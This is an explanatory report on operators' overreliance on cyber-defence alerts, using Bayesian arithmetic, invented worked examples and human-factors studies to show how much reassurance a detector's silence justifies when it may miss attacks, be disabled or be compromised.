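# Overreliance on cyber-defence alerts: when the system misses an attack and its operators trust it

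## What is a missed attack, and what does it mean to rely on silence?

Automated cyber-defence systems monitor computers, networks and vehicles for signs of attack and alert their operators, the people who supervise the systems or act on their output. Overreliance on such a system means trusting it more than its performance justifies, so that its errors go uncorrected. This is hardest to notice when the system misses an attack, because it raises no alert and the operator sees the same thing as when there is no attack. Research on overreliance comes from computer security and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which has examined the same behaviour in pilots and radiologists.

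In a hypothetical case, one analyst from a hospital group's small security team is working the night shift. Her dashboard shows no open alerts and a green mark beside every monitoring tool. Six days earlier, an intruder signed in with an employee's stolen password and is now copying patient records to a computer outside the hospital. Her screen looks the same as on an ordinary night, so she turns to an overdue report. By most standards she is doing her job. Whether she should look further depends on how good her tools are, whether they still work, and what else she could examine.

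### From sensor to human decision

The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes the SOC as the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Larger centres divide the work into tiers. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an arrangement in which tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and threat hunting (searching for intruders without waiting for an alert).

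All of them depend on detectors, which here means automated systems that decide whether to raise an alert about a possible attack. One common type is the intrusion detection system (IDS). NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines it as software that automatically monitors events in a computer system or network and analyses them for signs of possible incidents. Some IDSs monitor network traffic, and others monitor a single machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on individual computers that detects and can block suspicious activity. Young's *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (2021), a memorandum ordering US agencies to adopt EDR, describes it as combining continuous monitoring of workstations, phones and servers with rule-based automated response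 and analysis.

Suppose the hospital intruder's copying starts a program on a file server. The EDR software writes a record with the program's name, the account that started it and the time. Detection rules then test the record. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, describe such a rule as a standing query, a pattern that the software compares with every record in the stream. If the record matches, the rule sends an alert to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store for logs and alerts from many sources. Software may then filter, group or rank the alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines one scheme in which expert-written rules give each alert a risk score, so that analysts need not review every alert individually. A person first takes part at triage, when a tier 1 analyst decides whether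 the alert deserves investigation or is false. A colleague may then lock the account or disconnect the server.

If the record matches no rule, none of the later steps takes place. The record may sit in storage for months, but it is in no analyst's queue. Analysts can't make up for this by reading the records themselves, because there are too many. The survey of alert screening cites practitioners' reports of large SIEM installations that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day.

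### The four outcomes

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The invented counts below describe a month in which the hospital's detector examines 10,000 log-in sessions, 20 of which belong to attackers.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Hit: 16 | Miss (false negative): 4 |
| **No attack** | False alarm (false positive): 200 | Correct silence: 9,780 |

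Sensitivity is the share of real attacks for which the detector raises an alert. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. (Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics from which the four outcomes come, uses "sensitivity" for something slightly different: how well a detector can tell the two kinds of event apart, wherever its alarm threshold lies.)

The hospital sees only part of this table. It knows there were 216 alerts and, after triage, has a fair idea which of them were real. It also knows that 9,784 sessions passed without an alert, but it does not know that 4 of those were attacks and the other 9,780 were harmless. A SOC therefore cannot calculate its detector's sensitivity from its own alert records, because that requires a count of the attacks the detector missed. The chance that an attack is under way when the detector is silent is a separate quantity, which depends on how common attacks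 are as well as on sensitivity.

Some misses follow from sensible settings. Attacks and ordinary work leave overlapping traces, so somebody has to choose how strong the evidence must be before an alert goes out. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold when one decision-maker works alone. With *P* for the share of events that are attacks, it comes to:

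threshold = (1 − *P*) / *P* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. With 20 attacks in 10,000 sessions, the odds against an attack are 499 to 1. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is 499 divided by 100, or about 5. The detector should therefore raise no alert for a session whose evidence is only three times more probable with an attack than without one, although such a session will occasionally be an attack.

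### Reliance and compliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways an operator can respond to a warning system. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem because there is an alert. Reliance is carrying on as normal because there is no alert. Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions*, apply these terms to intrusion detection, where a defender who protects the network after an alert is complying, and one who leaves it alone when there is no alert is relying. They also cite earlier research in which false alarms weakened both responses, while misses affected only reliance.

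Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect in a game where pairs of players acted as attacker and defender for 100 rounds. A defender lost 15 points by leaving a real attack unopposed and 5 points by defending when no attack came. Without an IDS, defenders chose to defend in 63% of rounds. With an IDS that was right 90% of the time, they defended in 29%, although attackers attacked about as often. Much of that restraint may have been reasonable, since a "no threat" reading from an accurate system is evidence that there is no attack. Douer and Meyer argue formally that if a detector is any good, its silence lowers the probability of an attack, so a rational user should ask for stronger evidence before declaring one. However, the players had an advantage over a SOC analyst, because they learned after every round whether an attack had taken place.

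Reliance becomes overreliance only when the operator trusts the detector more than its performance justifies. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects these with Meyer's terms, compliance and reliance. An error of commission is following automated advice that is wrong, even against better evidence, and it results from undue compliance. An error of omission is failing to act because the automated tool gave no prompt, although other signs of trouble were there to find, and it results from undue reliance. If the hospital analyst should have looked further, she is making an error of omission.

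The habits behind such errors are called automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also applies the term to cases in which people favour the output over information that contradicts it. Complacency is checking an automated system too rarely because it has usually worked. Researchers long treated the two separately, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a single model of both, based on how people divide their attention.

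"Complacency" is a disputed word. Alberdi and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Neville Moray, who argued that using it blames the operator when the problem is often the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who suggest that operators may know a tool is imperfect and still depend on it to save attention for other work. Alberdi and colleagues studied radiologists who used software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They found effects of automation bias even among users who reported mistrusting the software, which gives the objection some support. This report uses "complacency" only to describe how often somebody checks, not to judge the person's character.

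### Why a miss gives the operator nothing to react to

Alberdi and colleagues distinguish a false negative by the tool from a false negative by the person and tool together. When the software fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist still has the X-ray and may spot the tumour unaided. In a SOC, the first failure usually leads to the second, because the alert is what brings a record to the analyst's attention. The hospital intruder left evidence in a log on a file server, but the analyst would have to decide to open that log on a night when nothing suggested doing so.

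False alarms are easier to correct than missed attacks. An alert enters a queue at a particular time, and somebody has to close it. When an analyst investigates a false alarm, she finds an innocent explanation, and both she and the rule's author learn something about the rule. A miss gives her nothing to investigate and no moment when she has to decide, so her omission consists of a whole night, or six nights, spent doing other things. She doesn't learn from it at the time either, because a miss and a correct silence feel the same to her. Each adds another uneventful shift to her experience of a tool that seems to work.

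That leaves threat hunting as the main way for a person to find attacks the detector has missed. A draft US bill published by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) defines threat hunting as repeatedly searching systems for threats that "evade detection by automated threat detection systems".

### Three ways in which silence can be false

**The detector works but does not recognise the attack.** The attack's traces may fall below the alert threshold, no rule may describe them, or someone may have narrowed a rule that once covered them. When a rule produces too many false alarms, analysts commonly add an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in particular circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan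 and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% were still in force three years after they were introduced. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for an attack technique. These figures show that detectors can become narrower through a series of reasonable decisions that people rarely revisit, but not that any exclusion led to a missed attack. They also describe published rules, which organisations adapt before use.

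**The detector has broken, or somebody has switched it off.** A sensor crashes, a server stops forwarding its logs, or an intruder disables the software. If the detector gives no sign of the change, this is a silent failure. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article by David S for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, lists monitoring arrangements and warns that all of this "is to no avail if the logging stops working ...". The detector's tested sensitivity doesn't apply while it is down. If the hospital's 80% detector is down for three days in a month of thirty, and attacks fall evenly across the month, its real sensitivity is 72%. If an intruder caused the outage, attacks do not fall evenly, and the relevant figure is the detector's sensitivity during those three days, which is zero.

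**The detector has been compromised and reports that all is well.** In this case, an attacker controls the detector or its reporting channel and uses it to reassure the operator falsely. NIST warned in 2007 that attackers often target intrusion detection systems to stop them from detecting attacks. It listed the sensors, management servers, databases, consoles and the network between them as parts that need protection. Checking whether a sensor is running will generally reveal a dead one, but a compromised one may pass. Looking at a second indicator helps only if the attacker does not control that as well. If the hospital's alert list and its row of green marks both come from one management server, an attacker who controls that server controls both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several checks at once, so agreement between them is weak evidence that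 all is well.

Official definitions do not always cover all three cases. NIST's *False Negative* glossary entry gives two meanings. One is any instance in which a security tool fails to detect a threat it is meant to detect, which includes all three. The other, "incorrectly classifying malicious activity as benign", fits only a detector that examined the activity and misjudged it, not one that was switched off. The broader meaning is the useful one for a study of operators, because their screen looks the same in every case. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour, makes a related distinction by renaming its "Defense Evasion" category "Stealth" and separating from it a new one, "Defense Impairment". SigmaHQ relabelled its rules to match in April 2026.

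### Missed attacks and dismissed alerts

Sometimes the detector raises an alert about a real attack, and a person closes it as false or never gets to it. This looks like a miss from the outside, but the alert counts as a hit in the four-outcome table. The paper *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the US retailer Target, where security products did raise alerts amid a great deal of noise. The error was a failure of compliance, which is close to the opposite of overreliance, because the operators gave the system's warning too little weight. This kind of failure also leaves evidence, since an investigator can later find the alert, the time it arrived and often the name of whoever closed it.

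Automated filtering blurs the boundary between a missed attack and a dismissed alert. If a rule raises an alert and a second program discards it before anyone sees it, the log will show a hit, but the analyst had nothing to dismiss. For her, the attack was a miss. The second program counts as a detector too, since it determines which alerts reach her.

The distinction affects what a SOC should do next. A team that keeps dismissing real alerts has good reason to want fewer false ones, and the market encourages this. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, found that automated tools compete on low false-positive rates. But the usual ways to reduce false alerts are to raise the threshold or add an exclusion, and either can turn some future hits into misses. In the hospital's table, if such a change removed 150 of the 200 false alarms, the analyst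 would notice by the end of the week, but she couldn't tell from her screen if it also raised the misses from four to six.

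## How much reassurance does the absence of an alert justify?

Silence from a working detector is evidence that there is no attack, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. The rule is a standard result in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new information. For a computer whose detector is silent, it gives:

risk after silence = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

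The base rate, *p*, is the share of all computers that intruders control. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of intrusions the detector catches, so 1 − *s* is the share it misses. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of clean computers that set off an alert, so 1 − *f* is the share that don't. The top of the fraction is the share of all computers that have both an intruder and a silent detector. The bottom is the share that have a silent detector, with or without an intruder.

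In an invented network of 10,000 hosts (individual computers), intruders control 100, or 1%. The detector flags 90% of the compromised hosts (its sensitivity) and 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, producing 90 correct alerts and 495 false alarms. Of the 9,415 hosts without an alert, 10 are compromised. The absence of an alert therefore lowers a host's risk of being compromised from 1% to about 0.11%.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, use the same arithmetic in a design for software that would automatically isolate parts of a company's network. They put the chance of a serious breach on a given day at 2%. Their detector catches 90% of attacks and has a 3% false-alarm rate, so the absence of an alert lowers the estimate to 0.21%. They acknowledge that they treat sensitivity as constant and alerts as independent of one another, but an intruder can violate both assumptions.

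The formula also applies only where a detector could have raised an alert. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) presents a method for estimating how far an attack has progressed through a network. The method records "no alert" for a step of an attack only if a sensor for that step is in place. Otherwise, it leaves the reading blank.

The base rate, *p*, is usually the weakest input. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that handling it properly may require estimating how common unknown attacks are. A team that counts only the intrusions it has found will set *p* too low. It will then underestimate the risk of an undetected attack when there is no alert, because that risk is almost proportional to *p*. If intruders control 3% of the hosts in the example, the risk is 0.32%.

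### When the intruder disables the detector

Now suppose that intruders disable the detector in 40% of intrusions (also an invented figure). Of the 100 compromised hosts, 40 have a disabled detector, and the detector misses 6 of the other 60. That makes 46 compromised hosts among the 9,451 hosts with no alert, a risk of about 0.49%. The absence of an alert still halves the risk, compared with a cut of almost nine-tenths when the detector was intact.

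Buying a better detector would hardly help. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would eliminate the 6 ordinary misses but not the 40 detectors that no longer work, leaving a risk of 0.42%. The team would gain far more by checking which detectors still work, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Impair Defenses* entry advises organisations to do periodically for tools such as EDR.

Software can also treat a sensor's condition as an unknown to estimate. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) does this for a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. The method estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates it at every time step. It still depends on alerts from an anomaly detector whose error rates the designer has to know.

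### Three quiet nights

An analyst usually has several readings to go on. Suppose the detector examines each host once a night and has been silent about one host for three nights. If intruders leave the detector alone and each night's miss is independent of the others, an intruder has a 10% chance of escaping notice on any one night and a one in a thousand chance of escaping on all three. The risk that the host is compromised falls to about 0.001%. If the intruder disabled the detector before the first reading and it stays disabled, the later readings add no information. With detectors disabled in 40% of intrusions, the risk after three silent nights is about 0.47%.

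| Silent nights in a row | Risk if misses are independent and nobody disables the detector | Risk if intruders disable it in 40% of cases and it stays disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.47% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.67% |
| 30 | practically zero | 1.85% |

The risk in the right-hand column eventually rises above where it started because a long silence makes it more likely that the detector is dead. In this example, a working detector on a clean host gives a false alarm about one night in twenty, so a month without any is slightly unusual, whereas a dead detector is always quiet. The rise depends on false alarms occurring at random on clean hosts, which is doubtful. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre and found them heavily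 clustered, with 2.3% of the targeted machines accounting for 55% of the alerts about blocked attack attempts. If clean hosts in the example never set off false alarms, the risk would settle at about 0.40%. On either assumption, quiet nights after the first add almost no evidence of safety.

This is a numerical example of common-cause failure. One act by the intruder produces all thirty quiet readings, so together they should count as roughly one. They may still make an analyst more confident, since thirty quiet nights look like thirty successful checks. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023), a theoretical paper, states the general principle that a Bayesian should learn nothing from one-sided evidence that arrives whatever the truth is.

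Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. They started from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and used error rates from experiments with witnesses. They added a small chance that the parade is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether guilty or not. If one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. If one in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Disabled detectors are a worse problem because they are disproportionately found where there are intruders, whereas the study's parades are equally likely to be biased for guilty and innocent suspects.

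Very small calculated risks therefore deserve suspicion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that such a figure is the risk only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and that the chance of a flaw may be much larger than the figure. They take a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published number. The 0.001% in the table has the same weakness. A team that is 99% sure its detectors' misses are independent, and allows a 1% chance that the right-hand column is correct, should put the risk after three nights at about 0.006%, five times higher. Hossain and Calboreanu's program guards against this crudely, by setting a floor below which its estimate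 cannot fall, however long it goes without an alert.

How much reassurance a second detector adds depends on whether it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) considered two detectors that each catch 72% of intrusions. If the two work independently, only about 8% of intrusions get past both, and in their main example the expected cost of errors falls to less than a third. They had in mind detectors that use completely different methods, so these figures would not apply to two products that share a log source or a management server.

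Safety engineers commonly estimate this loss with the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The model divides a component's failures into independent ones and a fraction, beta, that affect all the components together. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of intrusions. If their misses are fully independent, all three miss one intrusion in a thousand. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, all three miss about eleven in a thousand. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants treat shared-cause failures as important contributors to risk. An attacker wants all the detectors to fail at once, so a beta estimated from accidental failures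 is likely to be too low for a network under attack.

### The base-rate fallacy

In the 10,000-host example, only 90 of the 585 alerts (about 15%) are real, even though the detector correctly classifies 90% of compromised hosts and 95% of clean ones. People tend to expect a much higher share because they overlook how rare intrusions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed what this mistake means for security.

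Axelsson imagined a small site that generates a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million are suspicious. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness is limited more by false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and judged that the fallacy "remains in effect".

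Axelsson also calculated the probability that a record is harmless when the detector raises no alert, and found no cause for concern. The probability is close to 100% whatever the detector's sensitivity, because nearly all activity on the network is harmless. The calculation is correct, but the reassurance comes almost entirely from the low base rate of attacks. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

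The reassurance justified by the absence of an alert depends on whether it is measured per event or per day. Suppose Axelsson's site groups its records into 100,000 events a day, and its detector catches 70% of intrusions. With two intrusions a day, any given event that raises no alert is 99.9994% likely to be harmless. Yet the detector misses about four intrusions a week, and on any given day there is roughly an even chance that it has missed at least one. The 99.9994% figure is useful for deciding whether to open a particular log, but it is badly misleading as an answer to whether anyone got in that day.

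### Lowering the threshold

If silence is not reassuring enough, a team can lower the threshold so that weaker evidence sets off an alert. Statisticians plot the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the sensitivity a detector achieves at each false-alarm rate. Ulvila and Gaffney give such a curve for a detector modelled on one from a 1998 trial by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On one simulated day, the trial had 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions. Applying the curve to that day gives these approximate counts:

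| Setting | False alarms | Intrusions caught | Intrusions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Fairly strict | 33 | 28 | 15 |
| Fairly loose | 66 | 30 | 13 |
| Loosest | 99 | 31 | 12 |

The loosest setting catches five more intrusions than the strictest but raises 86 more false alarms. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, as Ulvila and Gaffney assume, the loosest setting is the best of these, but it still misses more than a quarter of the intrusions.

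Teams can sometimes reduce both missed attacks and false alarms by changing the detector. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules written to match broad characteristics, which people believe improve coverage, significantly increased analysts' workload. When a SOC applied the study's design principles, it reduced the workload and kept its coverage. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model identified all 592 known attacks with two false positives. That is an impressive result for sorting alerts, but it is little evidence about intrusions that left no trace in the alert data, since nobody could have counted them among the 592.

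### An opponent who looks for blind spots

A detector's sensitivity is an average over a particular mixture of attacks, and the attacker chooses the mixture, but all these calculations treat sensitivity as fixed. Axelsson reports that the best detector in the DARPA trial caught between roughly 20% and 90% of attacks, depending on the kind, and that detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson also warned that once a detector is on sale, its makers cannot keep its signatures secret from intruders, who will vary their methods to avoid them.

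Suppose the invented detector catches 98% of common attacks, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 18% of the rest, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. If intruders all switch to the rarer attacks, its sensitivity falls to 18%, and the absence of an alert lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.86%. The team would not see this change in its records, because alerts would become rarer and the network would seem to be getting safer.

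Yang and colleagues' study gives some idea of sensitivity in a working SOC. Successful attacks are rare, and only 11 fell within the period for which they had alerts. The SOC's network monitoring raised no relevant alert for 4 of them, which other people or tools discovered. That implies a sensitivity of about 64%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The 64% is probably too high, because the count excludes attacks that nobody ever discovered. But the researchers had no access to alerts from software on individual machines, so the SOC's defences as a whole may have done better.

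In November 2021 an intruder got into one of the centre's database servers without setting off any alert. The first alert came two minutes later, because the intruder had begun scanning hundreds of other machines from that server. Yang and colleagues note that an intruder who had stayed quiet could have been difficult to detect. They also report that, after missing a case of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, the SOC wrote new rules that caught a later case. So past sensitivity can also understate present sensitivity, at least for attacks that resemble one the SOC missed before.

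### When is it reasonable to rely on silence?

No team can examine everything its detectors pass over, so the sensible question is whether one more check is worth its price. A check is worthwhile when:

cost of the check < remaining risk × loss the check would prevent

Suppose that examining a host by hand costs $500 and that finding an intruder in time prevents a loss of $200,000. The check is then worthwhile if the risk of an intruder is above 0.25%. With an intact detector, the risk when there is no alert is 0.11%, so the check is worth about $212 and the analyst is right to skip it. If intruders disable the detector in 40% of cases, the check is worth about $970 and she should do it. After three nights without an alert, the check is worth about $2 if misses are independent, and about $940 if a disabled detector stays disabled. The decision therefore depends on what the team knows about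 how its detectors fail and on the quality of the check. A check that finds only half the intruders is worth half as much, and one that relies on data from the same compromised server is worth nothing.

A risk too small to justify isolating a network may still justify checking for an attack. Hossain and Calboreanu base their example on the 2023 breach at MGM Resorts, with an expected loss of about $68 million from a breach left alone and a cost of $15 million to contain one. (The $15 million is a rough stand-in, taken from the estimated ransom that another casino company, Caesars, paid.) They would isolate the network only when the chance of an attack reached 21.9%. The 0.21% chance that remains without an alert is far below that threshold, but the expected loss is still about $144,000, enough to pay for a good deal of checking.

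In some conditions an operator should disregard the absence of an alert. Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that if a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm and more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions, the cheapest policy is to treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not it triggers an alert. In the DARPA trial the intrusion rate was about a hundredth of that threshold, so it made sense to rely on the absence of an alert.

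Checking the detector before the host is often the best value. In the example where intruders disable the detector in 40% of cases, 40 of the 46 hidden intruders are on hosts with a disabled detector. If the team can test whether a detector is working for $1 a host, and the intruder cannot fake the result, the full round of tests costs less than $10,000 and finds all 40. The risk on the remaining hosts, which have a working detector and no alert, is then about 0.06%, well below the level at which a $500 examination pays for itself.

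## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

Operators form their checking habits on the job, usually without working out what each check is worth. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how those habits change when an automated monitor works well, mostly with students at simulated aircraft controls. They have found several separate causes of reduced checking, some affecting how often people look at the evidence and others how much they notice when they look.

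### Attention goes to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. For some participants, the routine's sensitivity stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

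After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant sensitivity were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose sensitivity kept changing. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, which suggests that consistency, and not only a good record, contributes to complacency.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its sensitivity varied. So they could read the gauges and notice the failures, but had too little attention to spare in the busier version. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of a wider set of studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

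Steering is likely to win the competition for a pilot's attention. If she neglects it, the aircraft drifts within seconds, but if she neglects a gauge that an automated routine is already monitoring, nearly always nothing happens. Each uneventful glance at the gauge makes her steering a little less accurate and brings no benefit she can see, so she glances less often. The hospital analyst is in much the same position, with an overdue report competing against a file server log that has no deadline.

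A computer simulation supports the idea that ordinary learning can lead people to stop checking a system that usually works. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a network of simple linked units that adjusts with experience. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and people's recovery when the automation occasionally handed control back to them. It may not work as people do, but it at least shows that complacency doesn't require a careless attitude.

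### The aid replaces the operator's own search

In that experiment, the routine had taken over the monitoring. But many security tools leave the evidence in front of the operator and only add a prompt when something seems wrong, so in principle the operator loses nothing by having such a tool.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested this with 80 students. Each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a map for points where they had to press a button, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Across the flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students worked without an aid. The other half had an aid that announced events as they happened, but it missed six of them. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could miss events and told them that the other instruments were always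 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same evidence on the same part of the screen, so the difference came from having an aid that usually announced events. Missing an event because an aid didn't announce it is an omission error, a form of automation bias.

They did so even though, on average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in radiologists, some of whom relied on software they said they mistrusted. A survey that asks analysts how much they trust their detector may therefore reveal little about how often they check it.

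Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). But the students answered after the flights, so their attitude may have caused the misses, or their answers may only have described how they had worked.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But this count gives every event equal weight, and in security one missed breach can do more harm than many promptly handled alerts prevent.

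A second person may not catch what the first overlooks. In a further experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs with an aid that missed six events. They made 1.85 omission errors on average, and neither a second crew member nor a lesson about such errors made a significant difference. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments, so they too had other demands on their attention. According to Skitka, a parallel study of professional pilots working in pairs also found that automation bias persisted.

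### People miss more of what they rarely see

Even an operator who examines everything will miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for it in email security. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved messages containing sensitive personal information. Of those emails, 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks.

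An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed when attacks made up only 1% of the mail. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so a drop in the attack rate from 2% to 1% would lower accuracy by about as many percentage points as a drop from 20% to 10%.

Sawyer and Hancock infer a "prevalence paradox" from this. A better filter stops more attacks before anyone sees them, so the ones that get past it are rarer, and people catch a smaller share of them.

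Suppose a company's staff receive 60 malicious emails a month and catch 85% of them, so 9 succeed. The company then installs a filter that removes 95% of the malicious emails, leaving 3 a month. If staff still caught 85%, an average of 0.45 would succeed each month. If their catch rate dropped to 60% because malicious emails had become so rare, 1.2 would succeed each month, nearly three times as many.

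The filter is still well worth buying in this invented case, since it cuts successful attacks from 9 a month to 1.2. It could do net harm only if staff had been catching more than 95% of attacks before the company installed it. But the company may underestimate how many attacks will still succeed. A manager might measure the staff's miss rate in an exercise full of fake attacks, then multiply it by the filter's miss rate. This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, but because of the prevalence effect, staff miss a larger share of attacks when the filter makes them rarer.

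Part of the decline may be rational. By the threshold formula given earlier, a person deciding whether to report an email should require about 25 times stronger evidence when 1% of messages are attacks than when 20% are, and would therefore miss more of the attacks. Another possible explanation is that people become worse at telling attacks from ordinary mail. Someone who has only become more cautious about reporting will also report fewer innocent emails, whereas someone who has become worse at telling the two apart will not. Sawyer and Hancock favour the second explanation and describe a diminished ability both to detect attacks and to respond to them.

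The lowest attack rate in the email study, 1%, is high for a security operations centre. In one centre cited by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, only one alert in 10,000 corresponded to a true attack. The email results can't be used to estimate an analyst's catch rate at that level, because a logarithmic curve falls below zero if extended far enough. But it would be surprising if making attacks a hundred times rarer led analysts to catch a larger share of them than the clerical workers did.

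Machine-learning detectors can have a similar weakness, since there are few examples of rare events to learn from. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examines how such an imbalance in training data affects people's ability to judge when to rely on an AI system, and how it can compound their own neglect of base rates. A high overall accuracy score is little help to somebody who needs to know how the system performs on rare cases.

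### Does attention fade over a shift?

The idea that people lose concentration during a long watch is old. Researchers call this decline a vigilance decrement and have studied it in drivers, air traffic controllers and baggage screeners. The evidence from network defence is less clear than the idea's popularity might suggest.

*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes a simulated security console with three screens. The left screen showed icons for honeyfiles, which are decoy documents that no honest user has reason to open. An icon flickered when somebody tampered with its file. On the centre screen, participants rated the priority of incoming alerts from memory. On the right screen, they watched charts for an unusual number of alerts from one address.

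The 25 participants, who were network-defence staff and trainees, each completed two one-hour trials. In one, the task stayed at its hardest setting throughout. In the other, it started easy and became steadily harder as the flicker became more difficult to see, signals on the left-hand screen increased from 8 to 16 a minute, and participants had more to remember.

Performance declined for 24 of the 25 people when the difficulty rose, and improved for 24 of the 25 when it stayed constant. Fatigue alone does not easily explain this, because an effect of time on watch should appear when nothing else changes. Practice probably explains the improvement, and the increasing difficulty explains the decline at least as well as tiredness does. Even in the trial that became harder, scores on the right-hand screen went up.

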